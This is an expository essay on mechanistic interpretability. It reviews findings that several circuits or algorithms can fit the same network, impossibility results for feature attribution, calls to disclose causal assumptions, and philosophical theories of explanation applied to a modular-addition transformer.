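Redundancy could be rare in trained networks, since nobody designed it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for it by training networks small enough that they could list and test all the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

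They tried both of the field's main strategies. One strategy finds a circuit first and interprets it afterwards. It judges a circuit $S$ by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, disagrees with the full network $g$:

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = g(x_i)] .$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. To interpret the circuit, the researchers chose a threshold between "0" and "1", then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched each unit's activity.

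The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Suppose a researcher thinks a unit in the network represents "at least one". They run the network on the inputs (1, 0) and record that unit's activity. Then they run it on (0, 0), but set the unit to the recorded value. The same swap in the algorithm makes "at least one" true while "both" stays false, so the algorithm outputs 1. If the network also outputs 1, it matches the algorithm on this pair of runs.

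Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of all such pairs on which they agree. If there are $N$ possible inputs, and $b \leftarrow s$ means a run on input $b$ with the chosen value copied from a run on input $s$, then

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{algorithm}(b \leftarrow s) = \text{network}(b \leftarrow s)\big] .$$

XOR has four possible inputs and so 16 pairs. A perfect score is 1.

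| Found in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Average number of valid interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Interpreted circuits in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect, non-redundant alignments with two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, each in more than one place.

Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond about four gates brought no further reduction.

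They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were small enough to search, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. The whole network must have at least that many if the earlier layers contain even one.

These totals can suggest more disagreement than there is, because many of the explanations are very similar. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. Half of them label a certain unit "not both inputs are 1", and the other half label it "neither input is 1". Both labels fit because the unit has three levels of activity: high when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. Setting the threshold below the middle level gives "not both", and setting it above gives "neither". Describing the unit as counting how many inputs are 1 would avoid the choice, but the study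 allowed only two-valued gates.

Some of the algorithms are also near-duplicates. Four of the 56 formulas tried on this second network aligned perfectly, but two of those four differ only in where the "not" appears, and both are matched to the same units.

Real conflicts remain after removing the duplicates. In the same network, an explanation could assign "at least one input is 1" to either of two units, so the two-pathway problem also arises in a trained network. OpenAI's test of deleting each circuit would probably have ruled out many of the 85 perfect circuits, but requiring zero circuit error alone did not.

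### Causal abstraction with no limit on the mapping

A network may spread one of an algorithm's variables across a whole layer, so researchers sometimes look for the variable in the layer's activity as a whole rather than in separate units. They translate that activity into new coordinates, swap the coordinates that are supposed to represent the variable, translate back, and let the network finish its run. This procedure is based on the theory of causal abstraction, under which an algorithm correctly describes a network at a high level if some mapping connects their states so that interventions on one have the same effect as the matching interventions on the other.

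The translation is usually linear, typically a rotation, but the theory doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, as long as five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as pieces of text do.
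2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because the translation can itself compute the algorithm's answers. By the second assumption, a layer's activity determines exactly which input the network received. The translation can therefore compute what the algorithm would answer after any swap, and by the third assumption it can produce a pattern of activity that makes the network give that answer. So a perfect match is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

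The second and third assumptions are idealisations, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that some networks don't satisfy them. But their experiments suggest the problem doesn't depend on the exact assumptions. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and a task about names. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose its answer.

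When the translation was a neural network, the algorithm aligned perfectly with random-weight Pythia models of every size. It could also be aligned with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. All these networks break the fifth assumption, so the theorem did not guarantee these matches.

Linear translations gave more plausible results. In the largest model, their score rose during training, much as the model's own accuracy did, and came close to perfect only at the end. This may mean that the model represents the names linearly, a view Sutter and colleagues lean towards but say they can't justify formally. However, linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too were computing part of the answer. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear translations may miss what a network represents in other ways, but nobody has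 a principled rule for how much more freedom to allow a translation.

IIA fell to a low level when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the translation's training sentences. Testing on new names would have exposed the false match, which an ordinary test on new sentences with the same names would miss. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the perfect translation. On a simpler task about comparing numbers, one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a flexible translation, probably because the translation was still too small.

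### One explanation for opposite behaviours

Feature attribution can also have the reverse problem, where a single explanation fits models that behave in opposite ways. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both "complete" and "linear".

A method is complete if its scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and the model's average output over some comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Two popular methods, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

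The problem is easiest to see with one input. Completeness then fixes the attribution as

$$\Phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for this case and $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ is its average output over the comparison cases. Suppose that a bank's model uses only income, and gives an applicant a score of 0.5 when the average applicant also gets 0.5. Income then has an attribution of zero. But the formula contains nothing about what the model does with incomes slightly above or below the applicant's. The score could rise with a small raise, fall, or stay the same, and the attribution would be zero each time. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

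The theorem covers any two ways that a model might respond to changes in one input near a given case. Suppose that someone looks at the attribution and guesses whether the score responds to small changes in income. Their sensitivity is the probability that they say "yes" if it does, and their specificity is the probability that they say "no" if it doesn't, both for the least favourable model. Then

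$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

This result mainly assumes that some of the comparison cases lie outside the range of small changes the person cares about, and that the possible models include ones whose output can vary freely outside that range, as a neural network's can. It doesn't apply if the person already knows that the model is linear, because attributions then give the right answer. It also doesn't cover inputs with only two values, such as sex in the loan experiment. For very small changes, the plain gradient, a simpler method, answers the question correctly.

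A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attributions work for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

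Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The method would never raise a false alarm and would detect over 90% of real effects, assuming that the model's output can't change faster than its inputs. Checking large numbers of cases this way takes a lot of computation, but for an input with two possible values, one extra run shows whether changing it would have changed the decision.

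*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper includes a proof checked by the program Lean.

### Stating the questions first

Bilodeau and colleagues draw the lesson that people should define their task before they choose a method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a general proposal, which treats every explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model offered as a stand-in for the network. Researchers would have to state three things:

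- which questions about the network the surrogate should answer, and how much weight each gets (written $\mu$);
- which explanations they will consider (the class $\mathcal{E}$);
- how they measure the error in an answer ($D$).

The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the questions:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big] .$$

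The best explanation has the lowest average error. It is identifiable if no other explanation in the class has an equally low error, except those that differ from it only in ways the researchers have agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the coordinates.

Several familiar tests already have this form, though papers rarely present them this way.

| Test | Questions | Allowed explanations | Error |
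|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with this internal activity? | Linear classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output with everything outside the circuit switched off? | Parts of the network | Difference between the two outputs |
| IIA | What is the output after swapping a value between two runs? | Ways of matching an algorithm to the network's activity | Share of wrong outputs |

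Writing a test out this way separates two problems that need different remedies. If even the best explanation has a large error, the class is too narrow to describe the network. If several explanations have the same small error, either the questions don't distinguish them or the class is too broad, and researchers should report every explanation that fits. For the two-pathway network, someone who ran only the switching-off test should report that either pathway is enough, rather than claim to have found *the* circuit.

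Researchers can make an explanation look unique by narrowing the class of explanations they consider, but not by dropping questions. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, removing a question can only let more explanations tie with it. By contrast, someone who considered only {A} and the empty circuit would find {A} the clear winner. Under the proposal, researchers may do this but should disclose the class, so that readers can see that the uniqueness came from an assumption.

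The proposal is not independent support for Méloux and colleagues' findings, since both papers came partly out of the same French research unit.

### Do papers disclose their assumptions?

Economists who claim that one thing caused another normally state the assumptions behind the claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers who study circuits and features to do the same. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." Showing that a circuit reproduces the network's output validates the circuit, in the sense that it fits the data. Concluding that the circuit is *the* mechanism also requires assuming that nothing else in the network does the same job.

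Their main example is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2023 for the same kind of name task that Sutter and colleagues used. Wang's group found it by activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues later showed that patching can change a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. According to Lin and Liu, the 2023 paper never stated the assumption that patching leaves such pathways inactive.

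Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes. None had a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have proved an assumption false, although three included a partial check. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so with caveats.

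Lin and Liu acknowledge that the counts don't show how common these habits are, because they chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person rated them. They then had two people rate 30 papers independently, and again neither rater found a dedicated section in any of them.

That second result provides almost no evidence about dedicated sections, because the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text where such a section would appear. Lin and Liu defend the check as a test of what appears in the part of a paper that people read first. That is reasonable, but the check can't confirm what they found in the full texts.

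The raters also disagreed a lot. They gave the same rating for how fully papers disclosed their assumptions 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as presenting a good score as causal support, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend much on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and how they support it. They also ask authors to list their assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain what would change if one failed. They concede that these disclosures could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that some finding could contradict. Authors who see their work as engineering could avoid the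 requirement by not using causal language.

### Are several explanations a problem?

Having several explanations that fit may do no harm, as long as they all predict well. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously. They point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so people can use either without having to choose between them.

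For circuits, the reply works only where the predictions are the same. {A} and {B} both predict the two-pathway network's output on every ordinary run, but not what happens after someone changes the network. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit through which a loan model uses applicants' sex, and the bank deletes it. If a second pathway carries the same information, the bank's decisions may not change. The auditor's explanation would then have been little help in fixing the decisions, even though it predicted them well enough.

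Evidence from larger models conflicts on how often this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds several circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but regards them as different structures that carry out the same computation, which would make the variety fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not interchangeable in function. Both findings could be right for the circuits studied.

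*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests that whether conflicting explanations pass the same tests may depend on the question put to the model. The study tested every subset of each small group of units that supposedly produced a language model's answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two standard ways of switching units off, setting them to zero and replacing their activity with activity from other inputs, also gave completely conflicting results for the same units. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a unit without either miscalculating.

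The choice of examples can produce similar conflicts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that swapping the examples that define a behaviour for others with the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. This may be ordinary sampling error, which more examples would reduce. More examples would not help with the two-pathway network, because repeating the switching-off test leaves {A} and {B} tied.

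Breaking those ties requires different interventions, and in large models it is often unclear which ones. The two-pathway example was easy because it had only two parts to set. With 30 parts, there are about a billion combinations of on and off, and a pathway may matter only for certain inputs. Researchers have to guess which experiments are likely to distinguish between the explanations they care about.

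Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives a good example of such a guess. He studied attention heads, parts of a language model that move information between words, in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One head in Qwen looked as though it might represent which operation to perform in questions about clock times. Removing it and four other heads damaged the answers, and a simple classifier could read information about the task from similar heads. Restoring the head's original activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

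If the head represents "add", copying its activity from an addition question into a subtraction question should push the model towards adding. The copy raised the log-probability of the answer from the addition question by 1.21, but copying the activity from a question that asked for the *same* operation as the target raised it by 1.34. The head was therefore passing on something broader about the question than the instruction to add. Only this test, the fourth, could distinguish the two explanations.

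Quirke ran the full comparison in about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and no head passed all four tests. He doesn't conclude that the models lack a part that represents the operation. In a small model he trained, such a part formed in only one of three training runs, and the method found it. The method might still miss a different kind of representation in a large model, or one spread over parts he didn't test.

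## What do theories of explanation require of an account of a network?

Someone who finds that two circuits pass the same tests still has to decide whether either of them explains anything. That depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have debated since at least 1948. Their theories are easiest to compare on a single case, and a small network that does sums is a good choice because many researchers have analyzed similar networks.

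### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, where 14 + 107 is 121, which goes once round and stops at 8. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it rather suddenly began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

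Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that the trained network adds by rotation. It uses a frequency $k$, with $w = 2\pi k/113$, and proceeds as follows:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, so that $a$ becomes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and likewise for $b$.
2. It combines the two points to get the angle of the sum, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
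3. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

Adding with only one circle would be fragile, because the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network uses five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

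The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's final scores. For 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer, a simple formula with a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the unit's variation. Replacing those units' activity with the formulas raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 3%. The output weights use ten directions in the middle layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

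### Laws, interventions and mechanisms

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) treats an explanation as a deductive argument from general laws and particular facts. For example, a rod got longer because someone heated it, it is metal, and all metals expand when heated. The premises must be true, and the conclusion must not follow without the law.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) comes close to supplying such an argument for networks that add. It proves that if the weights of a two-layer network follow certain cosine formulas, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the network gets wider. If a very wide network has those weights, we can then derive that it will almost certainly add correctly. Hempel might have objected that the theorem is mathematics, whereas the laws he had in mind describe nature. The theorem also doesn't cover a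 transformer with 512 units.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks that learned modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. This pattern is more like a law of nature. If researchers could state exactly when it occurs, they could derive why the 113 network contains circles.

Hempel's theory also counts some derivations as explanations when they aren't. Given the answer 8, the first input 14 and the generalisation that this network adds correctly, one can derive that the second input was 107, but the answer doesn't explain the input. In the standard philosophical example, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

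James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) avoids this problem by requiring explanations to cite causes. On his account, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. We test it by changing the proposed cause in a way that affects the outcome only through that cause. The second input helps explain the answer, and not the reverse, because changing the input changes the answer but overwriting the answer leaves the input as it was. Even "if the second number had been 108, the answer would have been 9" explains a little. Deeper explanations let us answer more questions about what would have happened under other conditions.

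Under Woodward's theory, the experiment with the ten directions counts for a lot. Another set of experiments, in which Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's final scores, counts for less. Deleting any of the five key frequencies made performance much worse, and deleting everything else improved it. But these edits come after the network has finished computing, so they show which parts of the scores carry the answer but not what produced them. A stronger test would rotate the network's internal representation of 14 by the angle that corresponds to 5 on each of the five circles, and check whether the answer changes from 8 to 13.

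In *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver (2007) requires an explanation to describe a mechanism, a set of parts whose organised activities produce the behaviour. To show that a part belongs to the mechanism, a researcher should be able to change the behaviour by changing the part, and change the part by giving the whole system something different to do. The ten directions pass both tests. Removing them destroys the network's ability to add, and giving it a new pair of numbers changes the activity along them roughly as the formulas predict.

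What a mechanist would miss is the detail of step 2. A unit in the middle layer adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so how does a layer of such units multiply cosines together? He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, argue that earlier work had not fully explained how the units combine. They studied a simpler two-layer network with 512 units that adds modulo 23. Each unit settles on one frequency and one phase $\phi$ (how far its wave is shifted), so for inputs $x$ and $y$ its total is proportional to

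$$\cos(wx+\phi) + \cos(wy+\phi) = 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(x-y)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(x+y)}{2}+\phi\big).$$

For the mathematics, He and colleagues mostly assume that the unit squares this total, which gives

$$2\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(x-y)}{2}\big)\,\big[1 + \cos(w(x+y)+2\phi)\big].$$

The unit then votes for each candidate $c$ with weight $\cos(wc+2\phi)$, where the phase is exactly twice the phase at the input. Because the units' phases are spread evenly around the circle, everything that still depends on $\phi$ cancels when the network adds up the votes. The average vote is

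$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(x-y)}{2}\big)\,\cos(w(x+y-c)).$$

The second factor is the score from step 3. The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. Because of it, the votes summed over all frequencies also produce false peaks at $c = 2x$ and $c = 2y$, each a little less than half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5, the network's output has smaller peaks at 6 and 10 as well as the true peak at 8.

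He and colleagues' derivation has the sort of detail that mechanists want, but it comes from a network with no attention heads. Craver distinguishes a mechanism that *could* produce a behaviour from the one that actually does. For the 113 network, the derivation still describes only a mechanism that could produce the behaviour.

### Unification and "why" questions

Philip Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, held that an argument explains something if it belongs to the system that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. By this standard, the strength of the rotation account depends on how much else it covers.

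Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found all the frequencies in use at once, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the mathematical tool used in those studies, and analyses the network in terms of exponents instead. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. So 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, and multiplying them means adding the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5. (Checking directly, 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7.) The analysis in terms of exponents found only a few frequencies and showed that the network multiplies by adding on a circle.

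*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for tasks that combine addition modulo several numbers, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it for an image-generating model that does modular arithmetic with images.

By Kitcher's theory, the account is incomplete wherever its pattern no longer applies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different types of network used different numbers of frequencies, and that changing the training settings could produce a different circuit. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that fits them all. That is progress by Kitcher's standard, but a more abstract pattern tells us less about any one network, and a mechanist could reasonably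 count that as a loss.

In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued that an explanation is an answer to a "why" question, and that the same words can express different questions depending on which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of reason they would count as relevant. For example, "Why does the network answer 8 to 14 + 107?" can express more than one question.

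- Why 8 *rather than 9*? Because the five cosines all peak at 8.
- Why 8 *rather than the wrong answer it gave early in training*? Because training penalised large weights, which gradually removed the memorised answers in favour of the rotation method. Without this penalty or something like it, Nanda and colleagues' networks never made the jump.
- Why does it get to 8 *with frequency 14 rather than 15*? Nanda and colleagues don't explain this. In He and colleagues' simpler network, frequencies compete within each unit, and the winner depends on the random weights at the start of training.

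By this standard, nobody can judge whether the rotation account is a good explanation until someone specifies what they want to know. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on what could count as relevant, so almost anything could explain almost anything. This becomes a practical problem when the person giving the explanation also chooses the question. John-Mathews's counterfactual explained why the bank refused a 26-month loan *rather than a shorter one*, so it could be true and still omit the applicant's sex.

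### Explanation without understanding

These theories also disagree about what kind of thing an explanation is. Salmon and Craver hold the ontic view, on which the mechanism that produces the sums is itself the explanation, whether or not anyone knows about it. On the epistemic view, an explanation is something that helps a person understand or predict.

An account of a network can be complete and accurate without helping anyone understand it. For example, a full record of how the network trained to add modulo 113 gets from 14 and 107 to 8 would run through more than 220,000 weights, and nobody could learn from it how the network adds.

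Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, use this separation to argue that neural networks are already explainable. They argue that four standard accounts of explanation, including Hempel's and the mechanists', apply to networks as they do to anything else in science. In their view, a complex network can still be explained, because even a very long derivation counts as an explanation, though people may not understand it. They use the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An interpretation can be exact or approximate, and can cover a whole model or only some cases. On their scheme, the full record already explains the answer 8, and the rotation account is an approximate interpretation of it.

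The argument clears up a confusion, and it seems right for Hempel's theory, as long as rules of arithmetic can count as laws. It is less convincing for the other theories. Craver requires the parts in an explanation to be relevant, but the full record lists every weight without distinguishing which ones matter. Woodward requires an explanation to show what would happen in other cases, and we can't learn that from a record of one sum without running the network again.

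### Whole systems and their parts

People who deploy a network often need to predict how it will behave in cases nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that the usual approach to explaining AI can't support such predictions. They call this approach "divide-and-conquer" because researchers match a separate method to each audience and setting. Researchers can use attributions and counterfactuals to answer narrow questions, but collecting more of them doesn't show how the system works as a whole.

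Their example of what gets missed is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A feature attribution might highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. From this, one can predict the same mistake for other objects and labels.

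Kästner and Crook want researchers to study large networks as biologists study organisms, by splitting a behaviour into sub-tasks, finding the parts that perform them, and then building the behaviour back up. Their main case is Chris Olah and colleagues' study of curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The curve-detecting circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 weights. To check whether the units responded to curves in general or only to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and it responded to the same images in much the same way.

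On its own, the hand-built copy shows only that the algorithm could produce those responses. The evidence that the real network uses the algorithm comes from the copy together with the earlier work of tracing connections. Kästner and Crook present the example as a proof of principle. It explains how InceptionV1 detects curves but not how it recognises a dog, so it falls well short of the whole-system understanding they want.

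Kästner and Crook answer the objection that large models have too many weights by arguing that patterns repeat and that an abstract description is often enough. They add that researchers who lack the right concepts can invent them, as biologists have done. Biologists still don't understand the brain, but Kästner and Crook point out that people who study a network know every weight and can run any experiment they like. The work is slow and expensive, but they see this as partly an advantage, because a demand for this kind of explanation would give politicians time to react before companies deploy risky systems. They also hope that findings will carry over from one model to the next. The evidence from the adding networks is mixed, since researchers still disagree about how similar even those tiny networks are.

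Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also want explanations to describe mechanisms, but they reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts. A biological neuron, for example, is part of one mechanism and contains others, such as the opening and closing of ion channels. No single level is the correct one, and which level matters depends on the scientist's aim. So experiments alone can't settle how to divide up a network. Researchers also bring assumptions about what a good explanation looks like, often without examining them.

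In the 113 network, the parts could be 512 units, five groups of units that share a frequency, or ten directions. The multiplication study is a stronger example, because whether researchers saw a simple mechanism depended on their choice of mathematical tool. But the choice isn't arbitrary. It is a fact about the network that exponents describe it much more simply than the usual frequencies do. Williams and colleagues can accept this, since they would judge a set of parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

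They also clear up an ambiguity in the word "feature", which can refer to something inside the model or to what that thing represents. In the adding network, a direction in the middle layer is a feature in the first sense, and the angle of the sum is one in the second. An experiment can locate the direction without establishing what it represents.

### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to say exactly what mechanistic interpretability is looking for. They define it as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

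- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network itself and not the software around it, such as search tools or the procedure that picks each word.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the model. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails, because there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" fails, because it gives no steps.
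- **Falsifiable.** A test could prove it wrong, as Lee and colleagues also require.

The third condition reflects the mechanists' view of explanation rather than Hempel's. None of the four conditions requires anyone to understand the explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a complete record of a network's calculations meets all four.

More broadly, they claim that a network that has learned to handle new cases already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation". A researcher's account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the model's activity at every layer as well as its output.

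Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's internal structure probably corresponds to something real, because networks make successful predictions about new cases. They adapt this from an argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories weren't at least roughly true. They then apply the same argument to a researcher's account of a network. If the account predicts the network's activity layer by layer, and holds up when someone intervenes on the network, it would be a miracle if the account were badly wrong about the mechanism.

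The second step, their conclusion that each network has a single ur-explanation, is weaker because tiny networks can have conflicting explanations that all pass a demanding test. Requiring explanations to match every layer would rule out some of these, such as a circuit that leaves out a working pathway, but it wouldn't help us choose between two descriptions that fit the same activity equally well.

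A network may have an explanation that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory optimism" for the hope that people can understand it. In the strong version, humans can understand everything that matters for a network's behaviour, given enough time and good tools. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They don't argue that either version is true, only that the field needs the weak one, because researchers can't explain a network to people in concepts that people can't grasp.

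The adding and multiplying networks offer mild support. The multiplying network looked unreadable until someone tried the right mathematics. But that mathematics already existed, and researchers chose these tasks because they are simple, so the two networks are poor evidence about a network that has learned something no human knows.

### Can explanatory virtues rank rival accounts?

The four conditions settle which explanations count as mechanistic but not which are good. For that, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which collects "explanatory virtues": properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw on Bayesian statistics, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and Hempel's idea of laws. The three virtues they consider most important are simplicity, fruitfulness (success with new data) and being hard to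 vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. Someone who patches a failing theory with exceptions pays for each one in complexity.

The virtues work well on easy cases. Here are three accounts of the 113 network:

| Account | Gives the steps? | Fit | Length | Use beyond the original data |
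|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record of the calculations | Yes | Exact | Over 220,000 weights | None |
| "It adds and takes the remainder" | No | Nearly all answers, but nothing internal | One line | Predicts answers to new sums |
| Rotation on five circles | Yes | 95% of the variation in the scores | A few formulas | Revealed the circuit forming before the jump in accuracy |

The one-line account fails the causal-mechanistic condition. The complete record meets it, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate such records poorly for simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. That leaves the rotation account, which is surely the right result.

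One of the formulas gives a stranger ranking. "Co-explanation" is meant to reward an account that ties many observations together, and for observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)} .$$

If the network always adds correctly, an account that predicts this gives every answer a probability of 1, so its co-explanation is $\log 1 = 0$. On a vaguer account, the network adds and then shifts the result by some fixed amount, with all 113 amounts equally likely. Each answer taken alone then has a probability of 1/113. But the first answer determines the shift, and therefore all the other answers, so the whole set also has a probability of 1/113. Because it leaves the shift unspecified, the vaguer account scores higher, with a co-explanation of $(n-1)\log 113$ for $n$ answers, which grows with every observation.

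It still loses on accuracy overall, so using all the formulas together wouldn't mislead anyone. But then co-explanation can't be a separate reason to prefer an account. "Unification", one of the virtues Ayonrinde and Jaburi most want the field to pursue, has the same problem, because its formula averages the same quantity over possible data.

A harder case is an ongoing dispute about the adding networks themselves. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two ways to carry out step 2. In a "Clock" network, the attention heads already produce the angle of the sum, which is a point on the circle. In a "Pizza" network, they only add the two original points, which gives a point inside the circle, and later layers finish the calculation. Zhong's group argued that networks with different kinds of attention learn different methods. Nanda and colleagues' network has the kind that Zhong's group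 associated with Clocks.

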